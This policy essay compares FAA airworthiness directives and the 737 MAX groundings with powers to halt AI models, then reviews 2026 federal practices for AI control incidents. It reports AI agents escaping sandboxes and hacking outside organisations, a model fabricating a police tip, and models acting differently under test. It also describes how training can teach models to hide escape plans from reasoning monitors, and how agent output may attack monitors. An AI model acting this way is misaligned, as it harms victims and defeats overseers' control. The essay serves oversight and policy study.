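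According to the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives (ADs)*, the manufacturer must also tell the FAA when it learns of a failure, malfunction or defect in something it made, design the correction, and build it into later aircraft. The duty to report is much broader than the one in California's AI law.

The FAA has faster and slower ways to act, and it used all of those below on the MAX.

| Instrument | How the FAA makes it | Use on the 737 MAX |
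|---|---|---|
| Ordinary directive | Publishes a proposal, takes public comments, then issues a final rule | The repairs required in November 2020 |
| Emergency directive | Sends it straight to owners and operators, who must obey on receipt | The new pilot instructions of November 2018 |
| Emergency order | The FAA's head declares an emergency and prohibits flights at once | The grounding of March 2019 |

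The ordinary process for issuing directives follows the Administrative Procedure Act, according to GPO, the federal government's publisher. It is slow because the public can comment before a rule becomes binding. "Grounding" describes the effect of any order that keeps aircraft on the ground and is not a separate legal category. The FAA has grounded aircraft by both emergency order and emergency directive.

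### What the FAA has in place beforehand

Directives depend on arrangements made before anything goes wrong. The FAA approves each design by issuing a type certificate, and manufacturers must build every aircraft to that design, so a flaw in one aircraft is evidence about all the others of the same design. Each aircraft also has an airworthiness certificate and an entry in a registry that names the owner, so the FAA knows whom to contact.

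In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents separately from the FAA. Under international rules, the only purpose of its investigations is to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame or liability. US law keeps the Board's reports out of lawsuits for damages, which gives witnesses less reason to stay silent. Prosecutors can still bring their own case. In January 2021, the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the government over what its pilots had told the FAA about the MAX, and the company agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion.

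PPD-41 puts both the investigation and the criminal case under threat response. This arrangement works better for a burglary than for an accident, because after an accident the people who know most are often the people who made the mistake.

### From the first crash to the grounding

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. Software called MCAS helped cause the crash. Boeing had fitted the MAX with larger engines, mounted further forward than on older 737s, which tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. MCAS pushed the nose down when a sensor on the side of the aircraft indicated too steep an angle. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

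On the Lion Air flight, the sensor gave false readings, and MCAS pushed the nose down again each time the pilots raised it. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. A different crew had encountered the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight and landed safely.

The FAA issued an emergency directive on 7 November, nine days after the crash. There were then 246 MAX aircraft in the world, 45 of them American. Operators had three days to add instructions to the flight manual on recognising the problem and switching off the motor that moves the tail. The directive did not name MCAS and required no change to the aircraft, so in effect the FAA asked pilots to compensate for a design fault.

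In December the FAA's engineers estimated what would happen if nobody corrected the software. They expected about 15 more fatal crashes over the 45 or so years that the fleet would be in use, with more than 2,900 deaths. The public learned of this estimate a year later, at a congressional hearing. It is possible to see how it could have reassured officials. Fifteen crashes in 45 years is an average of one every three years, so if Boeing needed six months to finish a correction, the chance of a crash in the meantime was roughly

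1 − e^(−0.5/3) ≈ 0.15, or 15 percent.

The FAA's assumptions implied an even lower figure, because the average reflects a future fleet of thousands and only a few hundred aircraft were flying. But a 15 percent chance of a crash that kills about 190 people is still an expected loss of about 30 lives. The estimate also rested on a single crash, so it could easily have been much too low. The FAA let the fleet keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software.

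On 10 March 2019, 132 days after the first crash, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. According to the Ethiopian investigators' preliminary report, the pilots had switched off the tail motor, as the FAA had instructed. They then could not raise the nose by hand. They switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

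China and Indonesia ordered their airlines to stop flying the MAX on 11 March. The FAA told other regulators that it still considered the aircraft airworthy. On 12 March, Singapore, Australia, Britain and the European Union closed their airspace to it, while the FAA said its review had found no basis for a grounding. Canada followed on the 13th. Later that day, after satellite data and evidence from the crash site had linked the two flights, the FAA issued its emergency order. Most of the world fleet, which had grown to 387 aircraft, was already on the ground.

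### Twenty months to return

The FAA lifted its order on 18 November 2020 and replaced it with an ordinary directive. The agency had published the proposal in August and received more than 200 comments. The new software compares both sensors and does not act if they disagree. It pushes the nose down only once per event, and only as far as the pilots can overcome. Operators also had to reroute some wiring, test the sensors, revise the flight manual, and fly each aircraft once without passengers. Pilots had to train in a simulator, which Boeing had worked hard to avoid when it designed the aircraft.

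Other regulators made their own decisions. The European Union cleared the MAX in January 2021, and Chinese airlines did not carry passengers on it again until January 2023. The conditions for returning the MAX to service were specific enough for an airline to know when it had met them. PPD-41's rule for dissolving a coordination group sets no such conditions.

### A faster grounding in January 2024

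On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737-9, a longer version of the MAX, as it climbed away from Portland, Oregon. The panel, known as a door plug, filled the space for an exit that the airline did not need. Nobody died. The next day the FAA issued an emergency directive that grounded 171 aircraft with the same part until their operators had inspected them. The agency approved an inspection method on 24 January, and flights resumed two days later.

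This time the FAA acted within a day, after one accident with no deaths and before anyone knew the cause. The remedy was easier, since mechanics could see whether a bolt was in place. The Board's investigators found that the four bolts meant to hold the panel were missing. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed the panel to repair nearby rivets and put it back without the bolts. Boeing had no record of the removal, and the investigators could not establish who had done the work. If the FAA had needed to identify the person responsible before inspecting the other aircraft, those aircraft would have stayed grounded indefinitely or flown again unchecked.

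### How the FAA failed on the MAX

The law allowed the FAA to ground the aircraft in late 2018, and its failure to do so was an error of judgement. A directive requires an unsafe condition, and the FAA had found one by 7 November. Part 39 does not specify how much risk is tolerable while the manufacturer prepares a correction. A grounding would have hurt Boeing and its customers immediately, while the benefit was preventing a crash that might not happen. The FAA had also approved the aircraft itself, and it was slow to conclude that it was unsafe. It was among the last regulators to act in March 2019, and those in other countries had less of a stake in the original approval.

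Delegation made this worse, because the FAA lets Boeing's own employees make many safety findings on its behalf under a programme called Organization Designation Authorization. *FAA Says Boeing Can Decide Whether Or Not Its Planes Are Safe* (Werner, 2026) describes this arrangement as standard practice in the industry. Boeing made MCAS considerably more powerful during the MAX's development, and some of the FAA officials who decided what pilots needed to learn did not know about the change. An international panel of regulators concluded in October 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's work on it independently.

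Late in 2019 the FAA took over from Boeing the issuing of airworthiness certificates for new MAX aircraft. In July 2026, Werner reports, it let the company certify its own new aircraft again. These certificates confirm that each aircraft matches the approved design, so Boeing's return to that role does not repeat the MCAS failure, in which the design itself was not properly examined. Congress had tightened the rules for design approval in December 2020.

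An AI regulator would face the same temptation to delegate, probably more strongly, because developers know their models far better than any agency does and pay salaries that governments cannot match.

### Building a directive for an AI model

Each part of the aviation system has a fairly natural counterpart for a model that runs on the developer's own servers, but most of these counterparts are missing for a model whose weights anyone can download.

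| Part of the system | Model on the developer's servers | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe condition | A dangerous ability or behaviour that tests or users reveal | The same |
| Type | A particular version of the model | That version and every altered copy |
| Registry | The developer's customer records | None |
| Operator | The developer, and any cloud company that also runs the model | Anyone with a copy |
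| Reach of an order | Stops the model everywhere | Stops official downloads |
| Return to service | A repaired version passes agreed tests | Old copies stay in use throughout |

The FAA's second finding, that the condition is likely to exist in other products of the same type, is easier to make for AI than for aircraft. Aircraft of one design may differ in age, maintenance and workmanship, but copies of a model are identical, so a fault in one is in all of them. The surrounding software, the instructions and the tools the model can use do vary. A regulator would therefore have to decide whether the type is the model alone or the model with its safeguards. OpenAI relied on this distinction when it left GPT-5.6 Sol on sale after the Hugging Face intrusion.

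The first finding is harder to make for an AI model. Engineers broadly agree that an aircraft should not dive without a command, but there is no similar agreement on how good at hacking a model must be before it is unsafe. Thresholds would have to be set in advance, and test scores would leave more doubt about whether a model is unsafe than a missing bolt leaves about an aircraft.

The rule on altered aircraft would transfer well to AI models. Businesses often pay developers to train a model further for a particular job, and a directive that covered only the original would leave these versions running with the same fault. The developer would know about all the versions on its own servers.

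A regulator could also adapt the exception that lets a grounded aircraft fly to a repair shop. After ordering a developer to stop offering a model, it could let staff run the model in an isolated environment to find the fault, with conditions on access and monitoring. Alternative methods of compliance would let a developer propose, for example, blocking a dangerous function instead of withdrawing the whole model.

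The registry would need the most new work. The developer's customer list shows who pays for the model, but not what would fail if it stopped. The FAA has less trouble with this because airlines and air traffic controllers have practised working with fewer aircraft. Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies* describes how, when a telecoms fault disrupted radar and radio links and flights were stopped nationwide, controllers followed standing procedures and safely landed more than 3,500 aircraft over four hours. A hospital that has built a model into its software would need its own fallback before a regulator could safely order a sudden shutdown. Directives often allow time for compliance, and an AI regulator could do the same, giving hospitals a few days and everyone else a few hours.

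### The Commerce Department's letter of June 2026

The US government has come close to grounding an AI model once, using a tool designed for something else. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June 2026 about its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The company needed a licence before any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, could use them. Gizmodo reports that it had less than 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic apparently could not reliably separate its foreign users from the rest, so it switched both models off for everyone.

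Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's briefing, calls the step unprecedented. The department used an "is-informed letter", which notifies a single company that it needs a licence to export something. This case shows that one order can stop a hosted model worldwide within hours. No aviation regulator has that reach. When governments grounded the 737 MAX in March 2019, each could close only its own airspace and restrict its own airlines.

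In most other respects the letter compares badly with an airworthiness directive. The government did not publish it, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* points out. According to Gizmodo, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited the export rules in the letter and did not mention cybersecurity. The concern seems to have been that people could get around the models' safeguards. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reports that Amazon and other companies had warned officials about this, and that Anthropic defended its safeguards when it shut the models down. An FAA directive would have had to identify the unsafe condition, and outsiders could then have judged whether Anthropic's models had it and whether its competitors' models did too.

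The legal basis was uncertain as well. Rozenshtein, writing three days after the letter, found the authority plausible but the facts unclear. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog was more sceptical. Export law covers the release of controlled technology to a foreign person, and the department has said that potential access alone is not a release. The essay suggests that officials could, in principle, have put the models on the government's list of controlled items instead. Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls, later told a House committee that no other agencies had reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

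Two weeks after the letter, Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). There were around 100 of these organisations, according to Engadget. On 30 June he lifted the restrictions on both models, 18 days after imposing them. The FAA also took 18 days in January 2024 to approve a way to return the 737-9 to service. Anthropic had reportedly agreed to look for security risks in the models and address them, which is a promise about future conduct, whereas each 737-9 had to pass a specified inspection.

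Commerce's staged return was sensible, because the organisations that defend critical infrastructure got the model first. But the power it used is poorly suited to hazards. It depends on foreigners having access, so it would not obviously apply to a model that was dangerous only when Americans used it, or to one that a developer was running internally. The government seems to have had no better power. Two months later, when OpenAI rated Astra's hacking ability as possibly Critical, the company itself decided what to pause and when to resume.

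### The European power to withdraw a model

The European Union does have a law written for the purpose. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission can ask the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict its availability on the European market, withdraw it, or recall it. Although this is formally a request, a developer that refuses can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to enforce these provisions since 2 August 2026.

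The Commission can act on grounds close to the FAA's. It can demand access to a model and evaluate it itself. If the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce that risk, even if no one has attacked anything. It can also hold talks with the developer first and make the commitments the developer offers binding, much like an alternative method of compliance.

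Europe also has the beginnings of a type register. Developers must notify the Commission when a model reaches the Act's threshold for systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has reached it if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Commission publishes a list of these models, but the list does not record who uses them.

A European order would apply only in the European market, so a developer could comply by blocking European users and carry on elsewhere. Foreign groundings of the 737 MAX had the same limitation in March 2019, but they still mattered because they left the FAA isolated within two days. European officials could play a similar part with American AI companies, and might act on weaker evidence, since they have less reason to protect those companies. If a model's weights are public, the Commission could make the developer take down its own copies, but the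 developer couldn't carry out a recall, which means disabling the model wherever it is in use.

### Who wants an FAA for AI

The most detailed proposal comes from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. His June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares advanced models to aircraft, cars and drugs, which are essential to the economy but can kill many people if badly designed. He wants independent testers to examine every model above a certain size for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that speeds up the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release. The testers could be a federal agency or private firms that the government authorises and inspects.

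Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which summarizes the company's accompanying legislative plan, limits the rules to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations by developers that earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on research. Fines would rise with repeated violations, and the plan includes safeguards against officials misusing the power, a risk that also worries Amodei.

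Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares the plans of leaders who prefer other agencies as models. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wants a body like FINRA, which the American securities industry funds to regulate itself under federal supervision. It would start with voluntary reviews before release. Sam Altman of OpenAI prefers an international forum modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Regroup Playbook recommends the UN's civil aviation agency as a model for global rules, arguing that AI, like aviation and unlike nuclear technology, is already part of ordinary life.

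The plans differ over who can stop a release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the evaluator in OpenAI's plan could not block a model, whereas Amodei's regulator could. According to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*, Senator Maria Cantwell proposed continuous testing and independent audits before release in October 2026, along with giving auditors the right to investigate serious incidents. By then, senators had left for the election recess without advancing a broad AI bill.

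Critics worry that the largest companies would write rules that only they can afford to follow. Axios notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers and security staff for a complicated certification process, while startups and open-source developers do not. This concern is reasonable, and Anthropic's revenue threshold only partly addresses it, because a small company that grew quickly would face the full rules just as it began to compete. The Trump administration has publicly resisted anything like "an FDA for AI", but Axios also reports that officials privately considered a hands-off policy untenable after cyber fears led them to restrict or delay models twice that summer.

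A different criticism, from a commentary in Fortune (2026), is that certification before release concentrates on how developers build a model and how it scores on tests, so it misses how the model behaves in use. This is a good objection to relying on type certification alone, since MCAS passed certification. But the FAA also issues directives for products already in service, because certification misses things. Anyone who wants an FAA for AI should therefore copy the directives at least as carefully as the approval process. Much of the debate has been about approval, although Amodei does want the power to reverse a release.

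Amodei compares AI systems to aircraft, but he thinks the most powerful ones may come to resemble weaponisable nuclear materials more closely, perhaps soon, and would then need stricter rules than he now proposes.

### A fault that does not stay still

An AI model may behave differently when it recognises a test, as the results on Astra suggest, so a clean inspection means less than it does for a wing, where a crack stays the same when an inspector looks at it. The FAA could also check the corrected MCAS against a short description of what it was supposed to do. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* explains that aviation certification requires engineers to trace every function of a program back to a documented requirement. Engineers cannot do this with machine learning, because the system learns its behaviour from data. Certifiers then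 have to establish the conditions under which the system can be trusted, which is difficult enough for a system with one job on an aircraft and harder for a general chatbot, which has no list of conditions it will meet.

The FAA's estimate of 15 crashes would be of little use for such a system because it treated each flight as having a small, steady chance of disaster. That is reasonable when sensors fail at random, but people who misuse a model do not act at random. Once one person publishes a way around its safeguards, thousands can use it the same day, so the rate of harm before publication is almost useless for predicting the rate after it. An AI regulator that waited for an accident rate to build up would probably wait too long, so it would need to lean towards the FAA's conduct in 2024 and act on the first serious failure.

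A grounded aircraft also stays where its owner parked it. After the Hugging Face intrusion, by contrast, an order to stop running the model would have stopped the agents but not removed the accounts and key material they had left behind. Anthropic's plan recommends developing ways to detect and shut down AI systems acting outside their developers' control, but the company describes its work on this as less developed than its work on biology and hacking.

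Until those exist, a directive against an AI agent would have to be paired with ordinary intrusion response on both the developer's systems and other people's.

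## The federal practices of October 2026 for AI control incidents

On 16 October 2026, after a summer in which several companies' agents had hacked outside organisations, three US agencies published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). The agencies were CISA, NIST's centre for testing advanced AI (now called CAISSI), and the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign electronic intelligence. The document contains ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. It uses "super intelligence", or SI, for AI because a recent executive order told agencies to use that term in official documents, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

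The October document seems to be the first federal advice on what to do once an AI agent has broken its limits. In the National Law Review, the lawyer Frances Green calls it the government's first effort to advise designers and deployers on the risks of AI agents, but she overlooks the guidance for organisations adopting agents that CISA (2026) and partner agencies in four other countries released in May.

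### From the Action Plan to the document

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to include AI incidents in existing response doctrine, best practices and the capabilities of response teams. NIST began with a workshop on 14 May 2026, attended by more than 400 people from government, industry and elsewhere, according to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026).

NIST's workshop slides, *AI Incident Management*, proposed two lines of work. One would update cyber incident response for attacks on AI systems. The other would cover AI misuse and malfunction, focusing on harm to national security and public safety. The second line groups misuse, which involves bad intentions, with malfunction, which does not, so NIST was sorting incidents by whether the AI system suffers the harm or causes it.

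In-Q-Tel (2026), a non-profit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, presented evidence that the second line of work was needed. It had analysed 169 AI incidents in 2021, some of which had no attacker. Its slides list causes such as unauthorised decisions, discrimination and user error, alongside deliberate ones such as poisoned training data. The analysis predates agents that could hack anything, so it provides little evidence of how often agents break out, but it does show that AI systems were causing harm without an attacker well before 2026.

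### The AI system as the source

The agencies define a control incident as one in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise policies, controls or security measures the operator imposed to define the task or keep people in charge. These can be explicit or implicit, so a break-in can count even if the operator never specifically forbade it. An incident can happen during development, testing or ordinary use, and it counts even if nobody outside the company is affected.

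"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed the agent to take the action. The agencies exclude, for example, prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text that the agent reads and obeys, and models with deliberately built-in backdoors.

A near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. It would probably be a near-miss if a company left an agent overnight in a test environment with an open route to the internet and the agent happened not to use that route.

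In a footnote, the agencies compare this with the definition of a cybersecurity incident in federal law, which NIST's incident guide also uses. A computer system or its information is the target of a cybersecurity incident, while an AI system is the source of a control incident. An event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's servers. But an agent could also send messages to outsiders, move machinery or make payments without permission, and these actions need not harm a computer. The police tip that an Anthropic model fabricated in July is an example.

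The agencies have therefore made the cause part of the definition, which PPD-41 did not do. Under the directive, an official can call an event a significant cyber incident as soon as the damage is visible, but nobody can be sure that an event is a control incident until they know why the agent acted.

### Ten practices in five stages

Most of the advice comes from ordinary cyber incident handling, and the agencies cite NIST's cybersecurity framework throughout. They do not separate old practices from new ones, so the division below is approximate.

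| Stage and practice | Familiar from cyber handling | New for AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare: 1. Technical controls | Giving each user only the access it needs | Keeping agents from coordinating; watching for copies of model weights |
| Prepare: 2. Readiness | Drills and outside auditors | Senior approval of the risk before training or testing |
| Detect: 3. Monitoring | Watching computers and networks | Watching agents' reasoning and outputs |
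| Detect: 4. Securing the monitors | Protecting logs from tampering | Expecting agents' output to contain attacks on the monitor |
| Respond: 5. Evidence | Time-stamped, tamper-resistant logs | Saving model weights and earlier versions from training |
| Respond: 6. Shutdown | Revoking credentials and rebuilding machines | Pausing similar agents automatically |
| Recover: 7. Checks before restarting | Rebuilding from a trusted baseline | Replaying the incident; avoiding recovery that teaches the fault |
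| Report: 8. Affected parties | Telling those whose systems were compromised | Giving them the agent's transcripts |
| Report: 9. Government | Legally required reports | Voluntary reports on what the agent did and why |
| Report: 10. The public | Disclosure where appropriate, as early as feasible | Little |

Only one of the ten items in the first practice has no reference to earlier guidance. That item advises companies to give agents instructions that make the limits of the task clear. An agent may well comply with such limits, whereas a hacker would ignore them. In AISI's simulations, Astra's supply-chain attacks almost stopped when the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly.

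Elsewhere the agencies treat the agent much as they would a hacker. They tell companies to design controls on the expectation that agents will frequently find and exploit flaws. They also warn that an agent's output may contain an attack on the monitor. The monitor is often another AI model, which could be misled by what the agent writes.

METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that leading companies rely almost entirely on AI systems to monitor and restrain models under test, because there is too much data for people to read (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*). For investigations, federal agencies recommend that people verify the key facts and that companies cross-check them with models from a different family than the one that misbehaved. A model from the same family might share the fault or tend to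 excuse it.

People at NIST's workshop gave another reason for automation, warning that agents' failures may unfold faster than human responders can react, MeriTalk reports. Disconnecting one computer may also achieve little, because an agent can work through many tools and accounts, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. The practices therefore call for shutdown policies that also apply when a monitor fails or is tampered with.

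Shutting down too much also causes harm. Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, warns in its incident response handbook that frameworks such as NIST's do not adequately address systems whose reasons for acting nobody can see. Responders who cannot tell how far the damage extends may suspend a whole system when suspending a small part would be enough. Recording what each agent does makes a narrower shutdown possible.

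The agencies also encourage developers to work with independent outside auditors. Johnson reports that critics think AI companies depend too much on small non-profits such as METR and Redwood Research, and should hire established incident response firms. But a response firm does different work, such as tracing stolen credentials and finding what an intruder left behind, while METR and Redwood explained why the agents had attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI used both kinds of help in July.

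### Replaying the incident

Before restarting its agents, a company should verify that its strengthened controls would have caught the incident. According to the National Law Review, the agencies suggest doing this by replaying the agent's recorded actions against the new controls. A developer that kept full logs has a record of every step the agent took. Responders to an ordinary hack can check that they have closed a flaw, but they seldom have a complete record of what the hacker did.

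A recording contains only the route the agent took, though. After OpenAI rebuilt its server in early July, the next agents got out through a different flaw. A replay of the first escape would have failed on the rebuilt server, and OpenAI would have taken that as a sign that the rebuild had worked.

Running the agent again on the same task would test more than a replay, because it could look for another route. But AI systems may respond differently each time, as ExecutiveGov notes, so a few uneventful runs prove little. Suppose that an agent still breaks out in 2 percent of runs. The chance that 50 test runs all pass without a breakout is

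0.98^50 ≈ 0.36, or 36 percent.

The company would need 149 runs to bring that chance below 5 percent. That many runs is practical for a short task but perhaps not for one that takes days. The calculation holds only if the agent behaves the same way in the test as in the real run, and the evidence on Astra is a reason to doubt that.

### Recovery that does not teach the fault

The agencies' most original advice, which they call training-safe recovery, concerns incidents that happen while a model is still in training. They advise companies to design recovery so that it does not reinforce the behaviour that led to the incident or make future misbehaviour harder to detect.

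The first danger comes from reinforcement learning. If an agent escapes its sandbox, finds the answer to its task online and receives full marks, training strengthens whatever it did to get them. If engineers then fix the sandbox but resume from the latest saved version, they are still using a model that has learned to look for ways out.

Punishing the behaviour can also make it harder to detect. If the model loses marks whenever its written reasoning mentions breaking out, it can protect its score by leaving the plan out, and monitors that read the reasoning would then detect less. OpenAI proposed a partial answer in guidelines of 29 September. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the company would penalise attempts to exploit the test environment but would not show the automated graders the model's step-by-step reasoning. A model can still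 learn to keep exploits out of whatever the graders do see.

The agencies' advice on evidence helps here, because a company that has kept intermediate versions of the model can restart training from one that predates the behaviour. It would lose the training done since then. It would also have to change the tasks that taught the behaviour, or the model would probably learn it again. In the Hugging Face case, that would have meant finding the tasks that had no solution.

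Ordinary cyber recovery has no equivalent practice, because restoring a server does not change the attacker's behavior. The practice is the document's clearest case of federal agencies extending the doctrine to a fault that was in the system from the start.

### Which emergencies the practices cover

The practices would have applied directly to the Hugging Face intrusion, and probably to the Medicare breach. They are much less useful in most of the other cases, because a control incident involves an agent that went beyond what anyone asked.

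| Event | Cyber incident under PPD-41 | Control incident |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike outage | Yes | No, there was no AI agent |
| Hugging Face intrusion | Yes | Yes |
| Medicare breach | Yes | Probably, if a small theft of data is "significant" |
| GPT-4o's flattery | Probably not | No, the model broke no limits |
| Astra's hacking scores | Doubtful | No, testers asked it to hack |
| Somebody using a published model to hack a hospital | Yes | No, a person instructed it |

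A worrying test result is not a control incident under the definition if the model only did what the test required. Astra's simulated supply-chain attacks might count as control incidents or near-misses, because nobody had asked for them. The agencies say control incidents can happen during evaluations, but the operator had built this simulation partly to see whether Astra would misbehave.

The practices rely on somebody being able to stop the agents. The agencies advise close attention to any channel through which an agent could copy model weights. This is sensible, because the later steps on shutdown and recovery work only on copies that the company controls. Published weights are a harder problem, because each person who runs a copy is its operator. Some might follow the practices, but anyone who wants to use the model for an attack would not.

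According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, CISA said the advice was particularly for companies testing unreleased agents with reduced safeguards. The chief operating officer of the security company Mitiga objects in TechRadar that this leaves out the victims. He is right that the practices give a hospital or a statistics agency little guidance on what to do on its own network.

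Victims would still benefit if developers followed the advice on reporting. Developers are supposed to tell everyone whose systems the agent compromised, including third parties that were not its final target, and to give the victims' responders timelines and transcripts. If OpenAI had sent Services Australia a transcript in September, its staff could hardly have mistaken an intrusion for a routine report of a flaw. The agencies also want developers to set up channels for receiving reports from outsiders. These channels would help only victims that could work out which company to contact, which Hugging Face could not do for several days.

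All ten practices are voluntary. The agencies want senior leaders to approve a training run or test only if they are satisfied with the risk, which is an improvement on leaving the decision to on-call staff, as OpenAI did in June. But those leaders are also responsible for the release schedule, and no regulator checks their judgement. In the National Law Review, Green expects the practices to become a benchmark for whether a company acted reasonably, and the new definitions to appear in contracts, insurance questionnaires and lawsuits. That would give companies a motive to comply, although a court would usually apply the benchmark only after someone had been harmed.

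The agencies also left a shared severity score for future work and told companies to set their own criteria in the meantime, so two companies could rate the same breakout very differently. They suggested that severity could depend on what the agent did and how much it affected systems inside and outside the company. Those factors would not require anyone to judge intent, which is part of the US cyber severity scale.

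### When nobody yet knows whether there was an attacker

Responders will often have to act before they know whether an event is a control incident. To the victim, an agent that decided on its own to steal a password looks the same as one that somebody ordered to steal it. Hugging Face was in this position in July, when it announced an intrusion into its systems.

The agent's operator can learn more by checking what its own staff told the agent to do and searching everything the agent read for planted instructions. Tampering with the model is harder to rule out, because investigators could read the whole transcript without noticing the phrase that triggered a backdoor. They would have to examine how the model was trained, and another company may have trained it. Responders reach a finding of "uninstructed" by eliminating the other explanations, and they may never eliminate all of them.

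Even complete records may not settle the matter when agents direct one another, as they did in the July attack. Those agents, taken together, were plainly acting without instructions, and the agencies' definition allows for several agents. But suppose one company's agent leaves a note on a public website and another company's agent follows it. For the second company, the note resembles a prompt injection, although no person meant to attack anyone. The definition excludes cases where an agent follows instructions from "any adversarial source", and the agencies do not say whether another AI agent can be such a source.

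Either mistake could have serious consequences. If responders wrongly conclude that the agent acted by itself, they may retrain the model but leave the planted text where the next agent can read it, and nobody will look for the person who wrote it. If they wrongly blame an attacker, they may clean up the affected machines and restart the same agents on the same tasks. A company also has a motive to blame an attacker, since that would make it a victim instead of the cause, which is a good reason to have outsiders check its finding.

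Stopping the agent, pausing similar ones, revoking credentials and saving the evidence are right whether or not there is an attacker, so responders can do these things before they know the cause. The cause matters more when they decide whether to retrain the model, whom to pursue and when to restart. Until they know it, the safest course is for investigators to look for an attacker while the developer keeps similar agents paused. PPD-41 already requires threat response and asset response to run at the same time, so federal responders would not need a new rule to work this way.

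### A possible handbook in two parts

The choice of label may matter more after NIST next revises its incident guide, SP 800-61. On 2 November, NIST published Internal Report 8621, its account of the May workshop. In a passage quoted by MeriTalk, NIST warns that life cycles built for conventional software "may fracture or be incomplete" when applied to AI. The agency is considering dividing the guide, with a Part A on cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems and possibly a Part B on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that may cause harm.

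This follows the two lines of work from May, and it would add harm without an intrusion to the standard guide. Part B might cover the flattering version of GPT-4o, which fits neither PPD-41 nor the October practices. But a team with a misbehaving agent on its network would not know at first which part to use. A common opening chapter, with the steps that apply whatever the cause, would solve most of that problem. Workshop participants also asked for consistent terms for classifying incidents, according to ExecutiveGov.

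Participants were also concerned about evidence. Ordinary monitoring of networks and computers may miss a prompt injection or a change in a model's behaviour, which responders need to see to identify the cause. NIST may therefore update its advice on keeping logs. However, records of prompts and outputs can contain customers' private information, and participants saw a tension between preserving these records for investigators and protecting customers' privacy.

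NIST also plans a community of interest for sharing lessons, and wants a group of developers and testers to discuss how to respond when agents break out. It has set no deadlines for any of this. Until the revision appears, organisations can use NIST (2025) for ordinary cyber incidents and the October practices for control incidents in training and testing. There is still no comparable federal guide for handling AI misuse or harmful advice.

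### Who would lead

The October practices are instructions for companies and do not specify which agency would run a federal response. Legally required reports go to CISA and law enforcement, while voluntary reports about control incidents and near-misses go to NIST's centre and the NSA. The voluntary reports should list the systems the agent compromised and explain its unsanctioned actions.

The White House also has a Super Intelligence Force. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, according to EdexLive's *White House plans cyber overhaul, expands hiring*, and its vice chair is Emil Michael of the Defense Department. Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, reported that CISA had no visible part in the group as of early November. Experts told him that without CISA, the group could struggle to work with critical infrastructure operators.

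CISA had expected a larger role. An executive order of 2 June directed it and other agencies to strengthen cyber defences against advanced AI. The next day its acting director, Nick Andersen, said CISA would help secure advanced models, use AI for defence and help organisations adopt it, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Prepares Wave of AI Initiatives Following New Executive Order*. CISA still co-wrote the October practices, two weeks after Trump named Clayton. It also had nearly 1,000 fewer employees than in January 2025, according to figures cited at a congressional hearing on 19 November and reported in MeriTalk's *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push*. The White House says CISA has since added more than 200 people in critical roles and expects to hire over 400 more.

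The task force has been working on matters that CISA usually handles. On 12 November its members discussed how to encourage critical infrastructure companies to report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. Michael described progress on national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents. A 2015 law that protects companies when they share threat information was due to expire in December, which would have made it harder to encourage companies to report attacks.

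The choice of chair is odd for incidents without an attacker, because the Director of National Intelligence has little to do in them under PPD-41. There is still an argument for Clayton while the cause is unknown, because intelligence agencies are best placed to determine whether a foreign government was involved. In July, that question stayed open for four days. Once they have ruled it out, most of the remaining work is repairing systems and warning other possible victims, which PPD-41 already assigns to CISA, and deciding when the agents can run again, which the developer currently does.

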